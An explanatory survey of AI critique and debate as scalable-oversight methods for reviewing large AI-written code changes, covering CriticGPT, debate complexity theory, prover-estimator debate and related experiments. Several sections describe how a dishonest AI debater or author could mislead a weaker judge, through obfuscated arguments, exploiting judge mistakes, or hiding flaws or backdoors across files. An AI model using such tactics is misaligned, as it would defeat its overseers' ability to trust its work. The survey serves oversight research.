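# AI debate and critique for reviewing code and other works too large to inspect in full

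## What is being reviewed, who judges it, and what are critique and debate?

AI critique and AI debate are methods for reviewing work that the reviewer cannot check in full. The work under review, or artifact, may be a program, a change to a program, a long report or a solution with many steps. A judge, who may be a person or a model, accepts or rejects it. In critique, a model called the critic searches the artifact for flaws and reports them to the judge. In debate, a second model, usually the one that produced the artifact (the author), defends it, and the judge decides after reading both sides. Researchers classify both methods as approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot evaluate unaided.

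A reviewer with one hour to check a 4,000-line code change written by an AI system has, on average, 0.9 seconds per line. One of those lines might be meant to restrict the program to files inside the directory `/safedir`, but test only whether a file's path begins with those characters. The path `/safedir-old/passwords.txt` passes this test, so the program would hand over a file from a directory it should never touch. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) shows a flaw of this kind in a short program by ChatGPT. In a 4,000-line change, the faulty line would look much like the lines around it.

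An hour is not enough for this. The contractors in that experiment, who had a median of five years' experience with Python, took a median of about fifty minutes to review one short answer. Much AI-written code gets less attention than that. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes awaiting approval) by AI agents. About 61% had no recorded review, agents alone reviewed another 23%, and only 16% showed visible human participation. One remedy is to keep the artifact small. *Pomona* (2026) describes a Bloomberg team that automatically rejects any pull request over 100 lines from its code-improvement tool. This limit suits small repairs, but a new subsystem or a long report may be hard to split into such small pieces.

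Debate dates from 2018, when Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two agents to argue before a human judge in *AI safety via debate*. They reasoned that a person may miss a subtle flaw in an answer, that another system could point it out, and that the first system could in turn point out any flaws in the criticism. They also considered works too large to inspect in full, such as a 100-page summary of the effects of quantitative easing, of which the debaters would reveal only small parts. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained language models to criticise summaries, on the premise that verifying a flaw is easier than finding one. People given these critiques found about 50% more flaws. McAleese and colleagues later trained critics for code.

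### Time, skill and access

The reviewer of the 4,000 lines may miss the bad line because they don't have enough time, though they would find it if they had a week. They may lack the skill to recognize the problem even when they read the line. Or they may lack access, if the rule about which directories are safe is in a file they don't have permission to open.

Each of these limits calls for a different kind of help. A reviewer who lacks time needs to be shown where the problem is, and can settle the matter in a minute once they see the line and the code path that causes it. A reviewer who lacks skill may be shown the same things and still be unable to tell whether the criticism is right, unless it comes with something easier to test, such as an input to run. A reviewer who lacks access depends on what others choose to show, and must at least know that the excerpts are genuine.

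Experiments usually impose only one of these limits. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) limited time by giving judges 90 seconds with a story of about 5,000 words and arguments for two rival answers. The same group's sequel, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments and allowed five minutes per judgement. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) gave judges no access to the full story. They saw only the debaters' arguments and certified quotations, and the quotations could cover at most 1.8% of an average story per round.

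Researchers often treat results about judges who have less information as results about judges who have less skill. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ask whether weaker models can assess stronger ones, but the weaker models in their main experiment "lack this information but are otherwise as capable". They acknowledge that access to information is only one way a model may surpass its supervisor. Julian Michael, in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, likewise presents a judge who has not read the story as a proxy for a non-expert. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call this limit on access artificial. They expect the lasting gap between people and advanced AI to include reasoning and knowledge as well, so they added tasks in mathematics, coding and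 logic where judge and debaters see the same material.

This distinction matters for code review. A reviewer with an hour is like the judge without the story in that they won't read most of the 4,000 lines. But the reviewer can open any line and read the code around it, so a misleading quotation is easier to expose. The hidden-story experiments do not show whether the reviewer could follow an argument about code they do not understand.

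### Five procedures for the same change

The reviewer can work alone or with one of four kinds of help. To compare the rewards, the table uses *r*, the degree to which the judge accepts the change. This follows Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), who in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* sample their judge model eight times and let *r* be the share of votes for the author. Six votes out of eight give *r* = 0.75.

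| Procedure | Who speaks | What the judge sees | Who gains from what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | Nobody | The task and the change | The author gains *r* |
| Consultancy | One model, without an opponent | The change, the model's case and its answers to any questions | The consultant gains when the judge adopts its position |
| Single-model critique | The critic | The change and the reported flaws | The critic gains from good ratings of its report, or gains 1 − *r* |
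| Critique with rebuttal | The critic, then the author | The change, the report and one reply | The author gains *r*, the critic 1 − *r* |
| Full debate | Author and critic, over several rounds | The change, or parts of it, and the whole exchange | In the original design, one side's gain is the other's loss |

A reviewer working alone samples the files that look risky and leaves the rest unchecked. Any assistance has to beat this baseline, which has different names in different papers. Kenton and colleagues (2024) call it direct question-answering, and their judge picks one of two given answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses "Direct QA" for a model that solves the problem itself. Its nearest equivalent to the lone reviewer is "openings-only consultancy", where the judge sees the problem and the proposed solution but no further advocacy.

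In consultancy, the author also defends its change, and nobody argues against it. If the reviewer asks whether a user can reach files outside the directory, the author might point to the path check and answer no. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline in which the consultant was assigned a side, and half the time that side was the wrong answer. They meant it to represent the worst case of training on human ratings, in which a model learns to sound right to people who cannot tell whether it is. Kenton and colleagues concede that assigning the wrong answer half the time probably makes the baseline weak. In open consultancy the model chooses its own answer, and Elasky and colleagues prefer this version because it does not force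 the model to argue for an answer that is wrong. A finding that debate beats consultancy is therefore stronger when the consultancy was open.

In single-model critique, the critic reads the change and attaches comments to particular lines. One comment quotes the path check and supplies `/safedir-old/passwords.txt`, which the reviewer can run to check the claim. Other comments may be wrong, and the author does not reply to any of them. The critic's reward differs between experiments. McAleese and colleagues had contractors rate critiques, usually with a description of a known bug in view, and trained the critic to earn high ratings. Kenton and colleagues in 2026 gave the critic a reward of 1 − *r*, which rises whenever the judge turns against the author, whether or not the reported flaw is real. They call this sequence of solution, critique and verdict a debate because the two models have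 opposed rewards. A result reported as debate may therefore come from an experiment in which the author never got to reply.

A rebuttal gives the author one reply. Suppose the author replies that another function cleans every path before the check, so the attack fails. If true, this keeps the reviewer from rejecting sound code, but if false, it gives the reviewer another claim to check, though a narrow one. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) instead has one model review the code and a second dispute the review, while the code stays unchanged.

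In full debate, the critic can reply. It might name the one place where the program skips the cleaning step, so the reviewer has only that line to read. Under the original rules of Irving and colleagues, both agents see the question, state their answers, and take turns making statements. The judge then picks a winner, and each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning. An agent that abandons its line of argument for a new one loses. The theory of debate addresses why one line of argument might be enough to judge the whole artifact.

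Later experiments loosened these rules. Khan and colleagues assign each debater a side and run three rounds, with both debaters writing at the same time in each round. Kenton and colleagues in 2024 also tried open debate, in which one debater argues for the answer it would have chosen itself and the other must oppose it. In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, the critic may agree with the author, and both can win or both can lose.

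Michael and colleagues scored both the judge and the debaters. The judge received log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The small penalty per round accounts for the judge's time. A judge who stops at once at 50% scores −1, while one who continues twice and ends at 90% on the correct answer scores about −0.25. Each debater received log₂ of the final probability the judge gave to that debater's side.

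### Models that discuss until they agree

"Multi-agent debate" is easily confused with debate before a judge. In multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own and settle on a joint result. This is usually meant to produce a better answer from the group, while debate before a judge is meant to produce a reliable verdict from someone who knows less than the speakers. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, finds that of 97 approaches with a defined way of reaching a result, 46.4% take a majority vote and 20.6% continue until the models agree.

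The theory of the group method is unsettled. *Debate or Vote* (2025) treats each round as a Bayesian update, in which a model adjusts its belief after counting its neighbours' answers. It finds that the models' average accuracy is a martingale, meaning that the expected value after a round equals the value before it. On this account, discussion adds nothing on average to a plain vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites this result alongside a proof by Hu and colleagues that discussion can outperform a majority vote under other conditions. Neither result settles anything about the 4,000 lines, because the models in the group method have no opposed rewards and no weaker judge to inform.

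### Counting flaws and mistakes

Suppose that the change contains 20 real flaws rather than one. A critic files 30 reports, of which 15 describe real flaws, each a different one. Recall is the share of real flaws that the critic reports: 15 of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of reports that are real: 15 of 30, or 50%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.60

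A critic can raise its recall by filing more reports, but its precision may fall. If it files 100 reports and covers all 20 flaws, recall reaches 100%, precision drops to 20% and F1 falls to 0.33. McAleese and colleagues found the same trade-off in their critics, as longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more spurious ones. Critics that balance the two differently can have the same F1. With 20 flaws to find, a critic that files 30 reports, 15 of them real, scores 0.60, and so does one that files 20 reports, 12 of them real. The second gives the reviewer 8 bad reports to check instead of 15 but misses three more flaws. Which critic is better depends on how serious it is to miss a flaw.

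Elasky and colleagues apply F1 to the judge's verdicts instead of to individual flaws. They average the F1 for correct answers and the F1 for incorrect answers to get macro-F1. Accuracy alone can hide a judge's failure to catch flaws. If 80 of 100 changes are sound, a judge who passes all 100 is right 80% of the time, but has an F1 of 0.89 on the sound changes and zero on the flawed ones, so macro-F1 is only 0.44.

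The term "false positive" is used for two nearly opposite mistakes. For a bug-finding tool, it means a report of a flaw that does not exist. Elasky and colleagues use it for a judge's endorsement of a wrong answer. Plainer terms are *false alarm* for a reported flaw that is not real (McAleese and colleagues write "hallucinated bug") and *false acceptance* for a verdict that passes a flawed artifact. A false alarm does harm when the judge believes it and rejects sound work. When verdicts serve as training rewards, Elasky and colleagues regard false acceptance as the worse error because it teaches the author that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

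### How researchers know the truth

These numbers are meaningful only if someone knows which flaws are real. Tests are the easiest way to find out. Elasky and colleagues ran solutions to 976 programming problems against test cases, and Kenton and colleagues in 2026 compared final answers in mathematics with reference answers. Both checks are quick and repeatable, but a test suite misses any fault that no test triggers, and a correct final answer may rest on bad reasoning.

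Researchers know which bugs they planted, so they can easily count how many of them a critic catches. Precision is harder to measure, because the code may also contain flaws that nobody planted. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into model-written code, describe each one, and confirm that a critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. These bugs were more severe on average, and harder for people to catch, than those that human raters had already found in ordinary model output. The naturally occurring bugs were biased toward ones people can catch, because they were collected only if a person had noticed them.

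Expert annotation can also be used for artifacts that no test covers. Qiu and Gill took 100 real pull requests, treated the human reviewers' comments as the truth, and used a model to decide which machine comments matched them. The model's agreement with human annotators was 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Under this standard, a critic gets no credit for finding a real flaw that the human reviewers missed, and its comment may be counted as a false alarm.

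Acceptance by maintainers, the people responsible for the code, is the measure closest to ordinary practice. The Bloomberg team merged 32 of the 39 pull requests from its tool, 25 of them with no comment or interaction beyond the mandatory human review. This is good evidence that the maintainers wanted the changes, but weaker evidence that the changes were sound, because a defect merged unnoticed also counts as a success.

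## When can one disputed place settle whether the whole is sound?

"This program has no bug" is a claim about every input the program could receive. A critic can refute it with a single input on which the program misbehaves. If a reviewer of the 4,000-line change enters `/safedir-old/passwords.txt` and gets the file back, the reviewer knows that the change is faulty, whatever the other lines contain.

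One critic is enough here, because the judge can confirm the failure without trusting the critic or repeating its search. If the critic reports nothing, the judge learns much less, because the change may be sound or the critic may not have searched well enough. The judge cannot test every path, since an alphabet of 64 characters allows about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ paths of 100 characters, so a judge who passes the change is relying on the quality of the critic's search.

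### When the flaw itself is in dispute

A critic might report that a function crashes when a list is empty, without giving an input that causes the crash. If the author answers that the list can never be empty at that point, that is a claim about every possible run, and the critic can refute it with one run in which the list is empty there.

Such an exchange can go several levels deep. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example about a pull request. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input, and the author traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The critic disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library function. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the production system runs a different version of the library. The judge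 can look up which version it runs without understanding the pull request.

The judge's opinion may change several times during a debate, so it matters when the debate stops. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday destination. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped at the passport objection would pick Alaska for a bad reason. The debate should end only when the losing agent expects that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind. If the last statement still changes the judge's mind every time, the method isn't working. Researchers can measure this by asking for the judge's opinion after each turn.

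A critic could also stall by rejecting one statement after another. To prevent this, Irving and colleagues have the critic name the *first* flaw. In their example, the critic of a proof thousands of pages long names Lemma 23.8 on page 1729, which concedes everything before it. If the author derives the lemma from an earlier theorem and definition, the critic can attack only the derivation.

Replies are worth the judge's time only if the judge could not settle the first report without them. In experiments on short programs, rebuttals added nothing.

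### What a limited judge can decide

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, to work out what debate could achieve in principle. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning it takes at most a fixed power of the question's length in steps, such as the square or cube.

With one model supplying evidence, this judge can decide the questions in the class NP, which are those where every "yes" answer has evidence the judge can check in polynomial time. One example is whether a program that runs quickly fails on some short input, since the failing input is the evidence.

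If two models take turns and play optimally, the judge can decide every question in the class PSPACE. These are the questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. One example is whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limited number of turns. PSPACE contains NP, and most researchers believe it is much larger, though nobody has proved this.

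The extra power comes from alternating moves. One model can establish claims of the form "there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*) is yes", where *H* is the judge's verdict and *q* is the question. If an opponent may answer with any *y*, the claim becomes "there is an *x* such that for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) is yes". In code review, *x* would be a program and *y* any criticism of it. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every", and if the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can reach PSPACE. A debate follows only one path through the tree of possible arguments, but if both models choose their best moves, that path gives the answer for the whole tree. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy and don't expect practical training to reach all of PSPACE.

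A judge can get beyond NP without a second model. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a judge who asks a single all-powerful prover random questions can also decide all of PSPACE. But his method needs a computation with an exact mathematical definition. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain that it fails when the computation consults an oracle, a black box such as human judgement or the web. The result about debate still holds in that case, which is the main theoretical reason to add an opponent.

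Chen and colleagues doubt that the two models in a debate will have equal abilities and that one of them will be truthful, so they look for cases where a single prover is enough. One such case is a *robust* computation, whose result stays the same if a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The judge can then spot-check a number of answers proportional to 1/ε. A large majority among many reviewers is robust, but the claim that no line of a code change opens a security hole is not, because one line can make it false. A random sample of 100 lines out of 4,000 would include that line only 2.5% of the time.

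### Finding one step in 1,048,576

Suppose a program runs for 1,048,576 steps. The author says it prints 7, and the critic says it prints 9. The judge can carry out a single step but not the whole run. Everyone agrees on the program and its input, and therefore on the contents of memory at the start.

The judge asks both models what the memory contains after step 524,288, the halfway point. If their answers differ, their accounts start to differ somewhere in the first half. If their answers match, the accounts start to differ in the second half. The judge then asks about the middle of that half, and so on. Each question halves the number of steps left to search, so 20 questions narrow 1,048,576 (2²⁰) steps to one. The models agree on the memory before this step and disagree on the memory after it, so the judge carries out the step and sees which of them is wrong.

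This works only if the honest model knows the true contents of memory at every midpoint, the contents are small enough to compare, and the judge makes no mistake on the final step. The run must also be deterministic. If the program uses random numbers, a dishonest author could choose them so that each step looks plausible but the final result is extremely unlikely. Irving and colleagues had no general solution for this.

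Even then, the judge has learned only what the program prints. If both models agree that the program hands over `/safedir-old/passwords.txt`, the judge still has to know that it shouldn't. If the specification omits that rule or states it wrongly, checking the run won't reveal the mistake.

### Doubly-efficient debate

The PSPACE result sets no limit on how much the debaters can compute. A debate of 300 questions could cover a run of 2³⁰⁰ steps, but no real model could carry out such a run to find the true state at the midpoint, so an honest model might lose because it can't compute the right answer.

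*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest model should need little more computation than solving the problem takes, and the judge should need far less. The honest model must also be able to win against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For a run of *T* steps that uses *S* units of memory, the paper's version of the halving method requires on the order of *T* log *T* steps from the honest model and *S* log *T* from the judge. For the run above, *T* log₂ *T* is about 21 million, or twenty times the length of the run.

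The number of questions that need human judgement stays constant, however long the run is. The intended uses include documents such as contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. A person would read a small, fixed number of sentences from a contract of any length, and only during training. Once the models are in use, nobody judges the debates, and the author model's output stands unless the critic objects, so a weak critic could let a flawed contract through by failing to object.

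People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the paper also has a protocol for uncertain judgements. Its example is a review of studies on caffeine and learning. The author leaves out one study and estimates a 3/4 probability that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If the critic objects, human raters look at the study, and the author wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4.

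This version needs a further condition, because tiny errors in many estimates could add up to a wrong conclusion. If no single judgement changes by more than a given amount, the chance of a final "yes" can change by at most *K* times that amount. The number of human judgements grows with *K*². For a run of *T* steps, the method saves effort only if *K* is well below √*T*, which is 1,024 in the example.

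The protocols also depend heavily on each human answer. If the verdict on a long contract rests on a few sentences, a rater who misreads one of them may reach the wrong verdict on the whole contract. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when human judgement is wrong on some questions.

### A judge who sees only a few pixels

Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment in 2018 with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten-digit images. The judge was a neural network that saw only four or six nonzero pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 48.2% of the time from four pixels and 59.4% from six.

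In the debate, two agents that could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels to the judge. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and neither could lie about a pixel. The agent whose digit the judge scored higher won. The researchers tried all nine false digits for each image and counted a success for the honest agent only if it beat every one. It succeeded on 85.2% of images when the judge saw four pixels and 88.9% when the judge saw six.

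These figures depended on the liar naming its digit at the start, which kept it from changing its claim to fit the pixels already revealed. When the liar could wait and benefit from any mistake by the judge, the honest agent won only 59.7% of the time with four pixels and 74.4% with six.

The experiment compared debate with random pixels, so it did not show whether one helpful agent would have done as well alone. Researchers who reworked the experiment in August 2026 added this comparison. They divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge four. In consultancy, one agent chose both the digit and the four cells. In debate, an opponent chose two of the cells. Both methods could test 1,296 options per image on the judge.

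The researchers also trained the judges on cells that the agents had selected, so that the judges could learn how agents choose evidence. After this training, debate had no clear advantage over consultancy. On MNIST, judges who could see the claimed digit were right 94.4% of the time with consultancy and at most 94.1% with debate.

Debate helped judges who had trained only on random cells. Across six versions of three image collections, the strongest agents chose the right answer 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points more often in debate than in consultancy. But debate beat a simple average of the judge's opinions over random cells by at most 2.9 points. The opponent seems mainly to have stopped the first agent from fooling the judge with unusual sets of cells.

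That protection could matter for human judges, since nobody can retrain them so thoroughly. The experiment gives weaker support to the idea that debate lets a judge decide harder questions. It may also favour random evidence, because you can learn far more about a digit from a few random cells than about a large program from a few random lines.

### Flaws with no single location

Most of the successful lies in the 2018 experiment involved the digits 8 and 9. A liar could pass off a 5 as an 8, for example, by revealing pixels that belong to both shapes. The honest agent's best answer would have been to reveal a dark spot where an 8 has a stroke, but the rules only let it reveal nonzero pixels, so it could not show that the stroke was missing.

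A missing check in a program causes similar trouble, because no existing line is wrong. If the omission makes the program fail, the critic can point to an input that triggers the failure. If the critic has only the code, it must claim that the check appears nowhere, and the judge can't confirm this without reading everything. A reply from the author helps here, because the author can show where the check is if it exists. If the author can't, the judge has good reason to believe the critic.

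Other faults arise from how several parts of a program interact. One file may return a time in seconds while another reads it as milliseconds, and each may look correct on its own. The critic has to name both files and explain how they interact. The judge still has little to check, but the search is much larger, since a program with 1,000 files has 499,500 pairs of files and about 166 million groups of three. Someone who plants a backdoor may spread it over several files to make it harder to find.

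Some properties, such as response time, belong to the system as a whole. A program that makes 10,000 calls of one millisecond each takes ten seconds to respond, even though no single call is slow. If the author gives a false total, debate can still expose it. The author states the total for each half of the calls, and at least one of these must be false. The critic picks a false half, and the process repeats until one call remains. Irving and colleagues think this works well when the parts combine by a simple operation such as addition, but they are unsure about other ways of weighing evidence. If both models agree on all the times, the only question left is whether ten seconds is too slow, which depends on what the users need.

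### Obfuscated arguments

A flaw may also have a definite location that neither side can find, even if both know the flaw is there. A chain of steps with such a flaw is called an *obfuscated argument*.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but there is no known fast way to find its factors. A dishonest author claims that it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The critic knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which one without factoring the number. If the critic guesses a range, the author divides it into ten smaller ranges and makes the same claims again.

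In this case, the critic might still persuade the judge by explaining the fast test. Honest debaters had no such option when a team at OpenAI held debates between people about physics problems. Dishonest debaters could build long arguments for wrong answers, and their opponents could not find the mistake.

The judge can't side with a critic who says only "there is an error somewhere", because a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument. Checking a few steps doesn't help much either. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, a judge who checks ten at random will find no error 99% of the time. This is a serious problem for the halving method and similar methods, which assume that the honest side knows which part to examine next.

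### Cross-examination

Cross-examination came out of OpenAI's work in late 2019, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. It involves questioning separate copies of a model that can't communicate with one another. Suppose that in one step an author uses "safe path" to mean the path as the user typed it, and in a later step uses it to mean the path after cleaning. A copy that sees only the earlier step must say which meaning it intends without knowing which will suit the argument later, so it is harder for the author to switch between them.

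In the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues combine this with a full written record. The author writes out every step, the critic names one it thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest critic can go through the record one step at a time, so the author can't hide an error by dividing its claims further.

The judge has to read very little of the record. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate the amount for a circuit, a computation made of simple logic gates with two inputs each. If the circuit has 1,048,576 gates, the judge reads 23 bits, of which 20 identify the gate the critic has named, one gives the gate's output and two give its inputs. They also prove that the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits whenever the answer depends on all *n* bits of the input, so the amount cannot be reduced much further.

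This doesn't count the work of the author, who has to write down more than a million values, or of the critic, who has to check them. For a pull request, the author would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that an argument people can follow may be far too long for an AI system to write, even when the version another AI system can check is short. The debaters then have to break down the short version during the debate, which brings back the obfuscation problem.

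### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, the protocol in the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the author (the prover) has to look for the error, rather than the critic (the estimator). The author divides its claim into subclaims, and the critic gives each one a probability without having to say which is false. The author then chooses a subclaim whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether that probability is too high or too low, and divides the subclaim in turn. At the last level, a human judges the subclaim directly.

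The author earns a reward when the critic's new estimates are inconsistent with its previous one in the direction the author predicted. The rewards grow each round, so an honest author who catches an inconsistency late can make up for earlier losses.

Suppose exactly one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which, so the critic gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the author picks is probably true, so the critic's estimate is off by only 0.1. If the author does the same one level down, the error is at most about 0.01. The author gains almost nothing from obfuscation because it can't find a large mistake in the estimates.

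But a dishonest critic can give the same estimates for a sound argument. Suppose that all ten subclaims are true and that the conclusion needs every one of them. The critic says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This would make the conclusion certainly false, yet each estimate is off by only 0.1, so the author is right but has no large error to point to.

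The protocol therefore works only for *stable* arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. For the argument that needs all ten subclaims, ρ is 10, the worst possible value for ten subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds do. A critic would have to discredit a quarter of the supporting studies to overturn that claim, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

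Stability also affects how many debates it takes for training to produce a useful signal, which is on the order of ρᵈ for *d* levels of subclaims. For three levels, this is about 64 debates if ρ is 4 and 1,000 if ρ is 10.

Code can easily fail this condition. If a change is safe only when every one of its 4,000 lines is right, the obvious argument for its safety is as unstable as possible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the author provide enough tests that the case remains good even if the critic doubts any one of them. They also suggest using proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, for claims that depend on exact details, and reserving prover-estimator debate for less precise claims.

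When no stable argument is available, the protocol rejects the author's case even if it is correct. A reviewer would therefore reject some sound changes, but an honest critic could still defeat the flawed ones. The July 2026 revision of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by defining stability with conditional probabilities instead of the overall probability of each subclaim.

The theorem also has practical limits. It guarantees the right incentives on average over many questions, but not a correct verdict on each one. The critic may need much more computation as the number of subclaims per level grows. Going from five to ten multiplies the proof's upper limit on computation by 65,536. The proof shows that a good enough critic exists but doesn't give a practical way to build one, because the construction uses the true answers at every step. Experiments with language models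 are needed to find out whether ordinary training can produce such a critic.

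## How well does a single critic find defects?

Researchers first used short texts to measure how many flaws a single critic finds and how many false alarms it raises. They have since measured the same things on changes in real repositories (a repository holds all of a project's files).

### Critiques of summaries

Saunders and colleagues asked people to find flaws in paragraph-length summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They trained their critic model to imitate critiques that people had written. In the assisted condition, each person saw up to eight of the model's critiques and could use, edit or ignore them.

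The assisted readers reported more flaws, but they might have accepted whatever the model claimed. To check this, the researchers had some writers plant a misleading flaw in a summary and later look for it in other people's reports. Readers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the assisted readers' criticisms valid, against 73% for unassisted readers, and the number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with help. The task was fairly easy, taking people at most about ten minutes, so the experiment is weak evidence about reviewers who lack the skill to judge a criticism.

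The researchers also compared how well a model writes answers, recognises flawed ones, and states the flaws so that a person can check them. They had the model write two summaries, then chose between them in three ways. A random choice reflects how well the model writes. Choosing the summary that the model rates as less likely to be flawed reflects how well it recognises flaws. To measure how well it states flaws, the researchers had the model criticise both summaries, asked people to judge how serious the valid criticisms were, and chose the summary with the milder criticism.

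For summaries, the model's ratings led to better choices than its criticisms did, and larger models did not close the gap. The same happened with logic puzzles, but criticisms did better than ratings on six-digit addition and multiple-choice reading questions. The gap on summaries may mean that models detect flaws they don't state. The researchers also mention that a model might instead recognise a careless writer's style and rate the summary lower without detecting any particular flaw.

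### Planting bugs to train a critic

McAleese and colleagues trained a critic, CriticGPT, to review code rather than summaries. Instead of imitation, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training favours the ones that score well. CriticGPT started from the same GPT-4 model as the versions of ChatGPT they compared it with.

Human contractors had to score the critiques, and they often disagreed about which of two was better. They agreed more often when they had a known bug to refer to. After editing a bug into ChatGPT's code, a contractor compared four critiques of the result, three by models and one based on the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor rated on a seven-point scale whether each critique caught the planted bug, whether it missed other severe problems, whether it contained nitpicks or invented problems, and how good it was overall.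 Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests, and the researchers suspect that noisier ratings caused this.

A separate reward model was trained to predict the contractors' overall ratings, and CriticGPT was trained to score well on it. By a rough extrapolation, a model without this additional training would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many planted bugs.

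CriticGPT also searched for a better critique each time it reviewed code. It had to quote part of the answer and comment on it, and it did this in four different ways. The reward model picked the best two attempts, and CriticGPT extended each of them in four ways, again starting with a quotation. One round of four and three rounds of eight gave 28 candidates. The winner was the candidate with the highest value of

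reward score + *b* × number of quoted passages

where *b* is a bonus for length. Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward score of 1.0 and one with four comments has a score of 0.7. If *b* is 0.1, the short critique wins by 1.2 to 1.1. If *b* is 0.2, the long one wins by 1.5 to 1.4. The researchers tried four settings, which gave critiques with about two, three, four and five comments on average, and they used the four-comment setting for most of their results.

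### What CriticGPT caught

On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. On planted bugs, they preferred them in over 80%. CriticGPT also caught substantially more planted bugs than the contractors, even though the contractors spent about fifty minutes on each answer and could run the code. The researchers attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and secondarily to their unfamiliarity with particular software libraries and the difficulty of the bugs. They expect some people could still beat the critic. CriticGPT also had an advantage because it was trained on planted bugs, so the 63% on natural errors is the more useful figure.

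Here, by contrast, critics could often state bugs that a classifier failed to recognise. The researchers trained classifiers to tell whether someone had planted a bug in a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54% of the time.

CriticGPT could also find problems outside code. The researchers ran it on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless, most of which were not about code. When it reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate test without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers first called flawless.

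The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were probably worse to begin with, while the 6% seems to cover answers rated flawless in general. People may also mark an answer down too readily when they have just read a criticism of it. The difference between the two figures therefore does not show that the critic made people four times better at finding problems.

Critiques made no significant difference to contractors' accuracy on a harder task. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competitive programming problem was correct, without running either one. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find pairs this hard to tell apart, whereas the critic, an early version without the search, had one attempt at critiquing each solution. More computation might have helped it. Still, this experiment is closer to a reviewer's job than the others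 because it measured whether people reached the right verdict.

### More claims, more false alarms

A critic is more confident about some flaws than others. Suppose it finds four possible bugs in a program, with a 90%, 60%, 30% and 10% chance of being real. If it reports only the two most likely, the reviewer can expect 1.5 real bugs and 0.5 false alarms. Reporting the other two as well adds an expected 0.4 real bugs and 1.6 false alarms.

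The length bonus lets CriticGPT's users choose a point on this trade-off without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues did not know which point was best for training other models. Finding out would have required collecting ratings and training on them separately for each setting, which was too expensive.

Better training can improve recall and precision together. On naturally occurring bugs, CriticGPT without the search scored higher on both than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. But it still invented problems much more often than human reviewers did.

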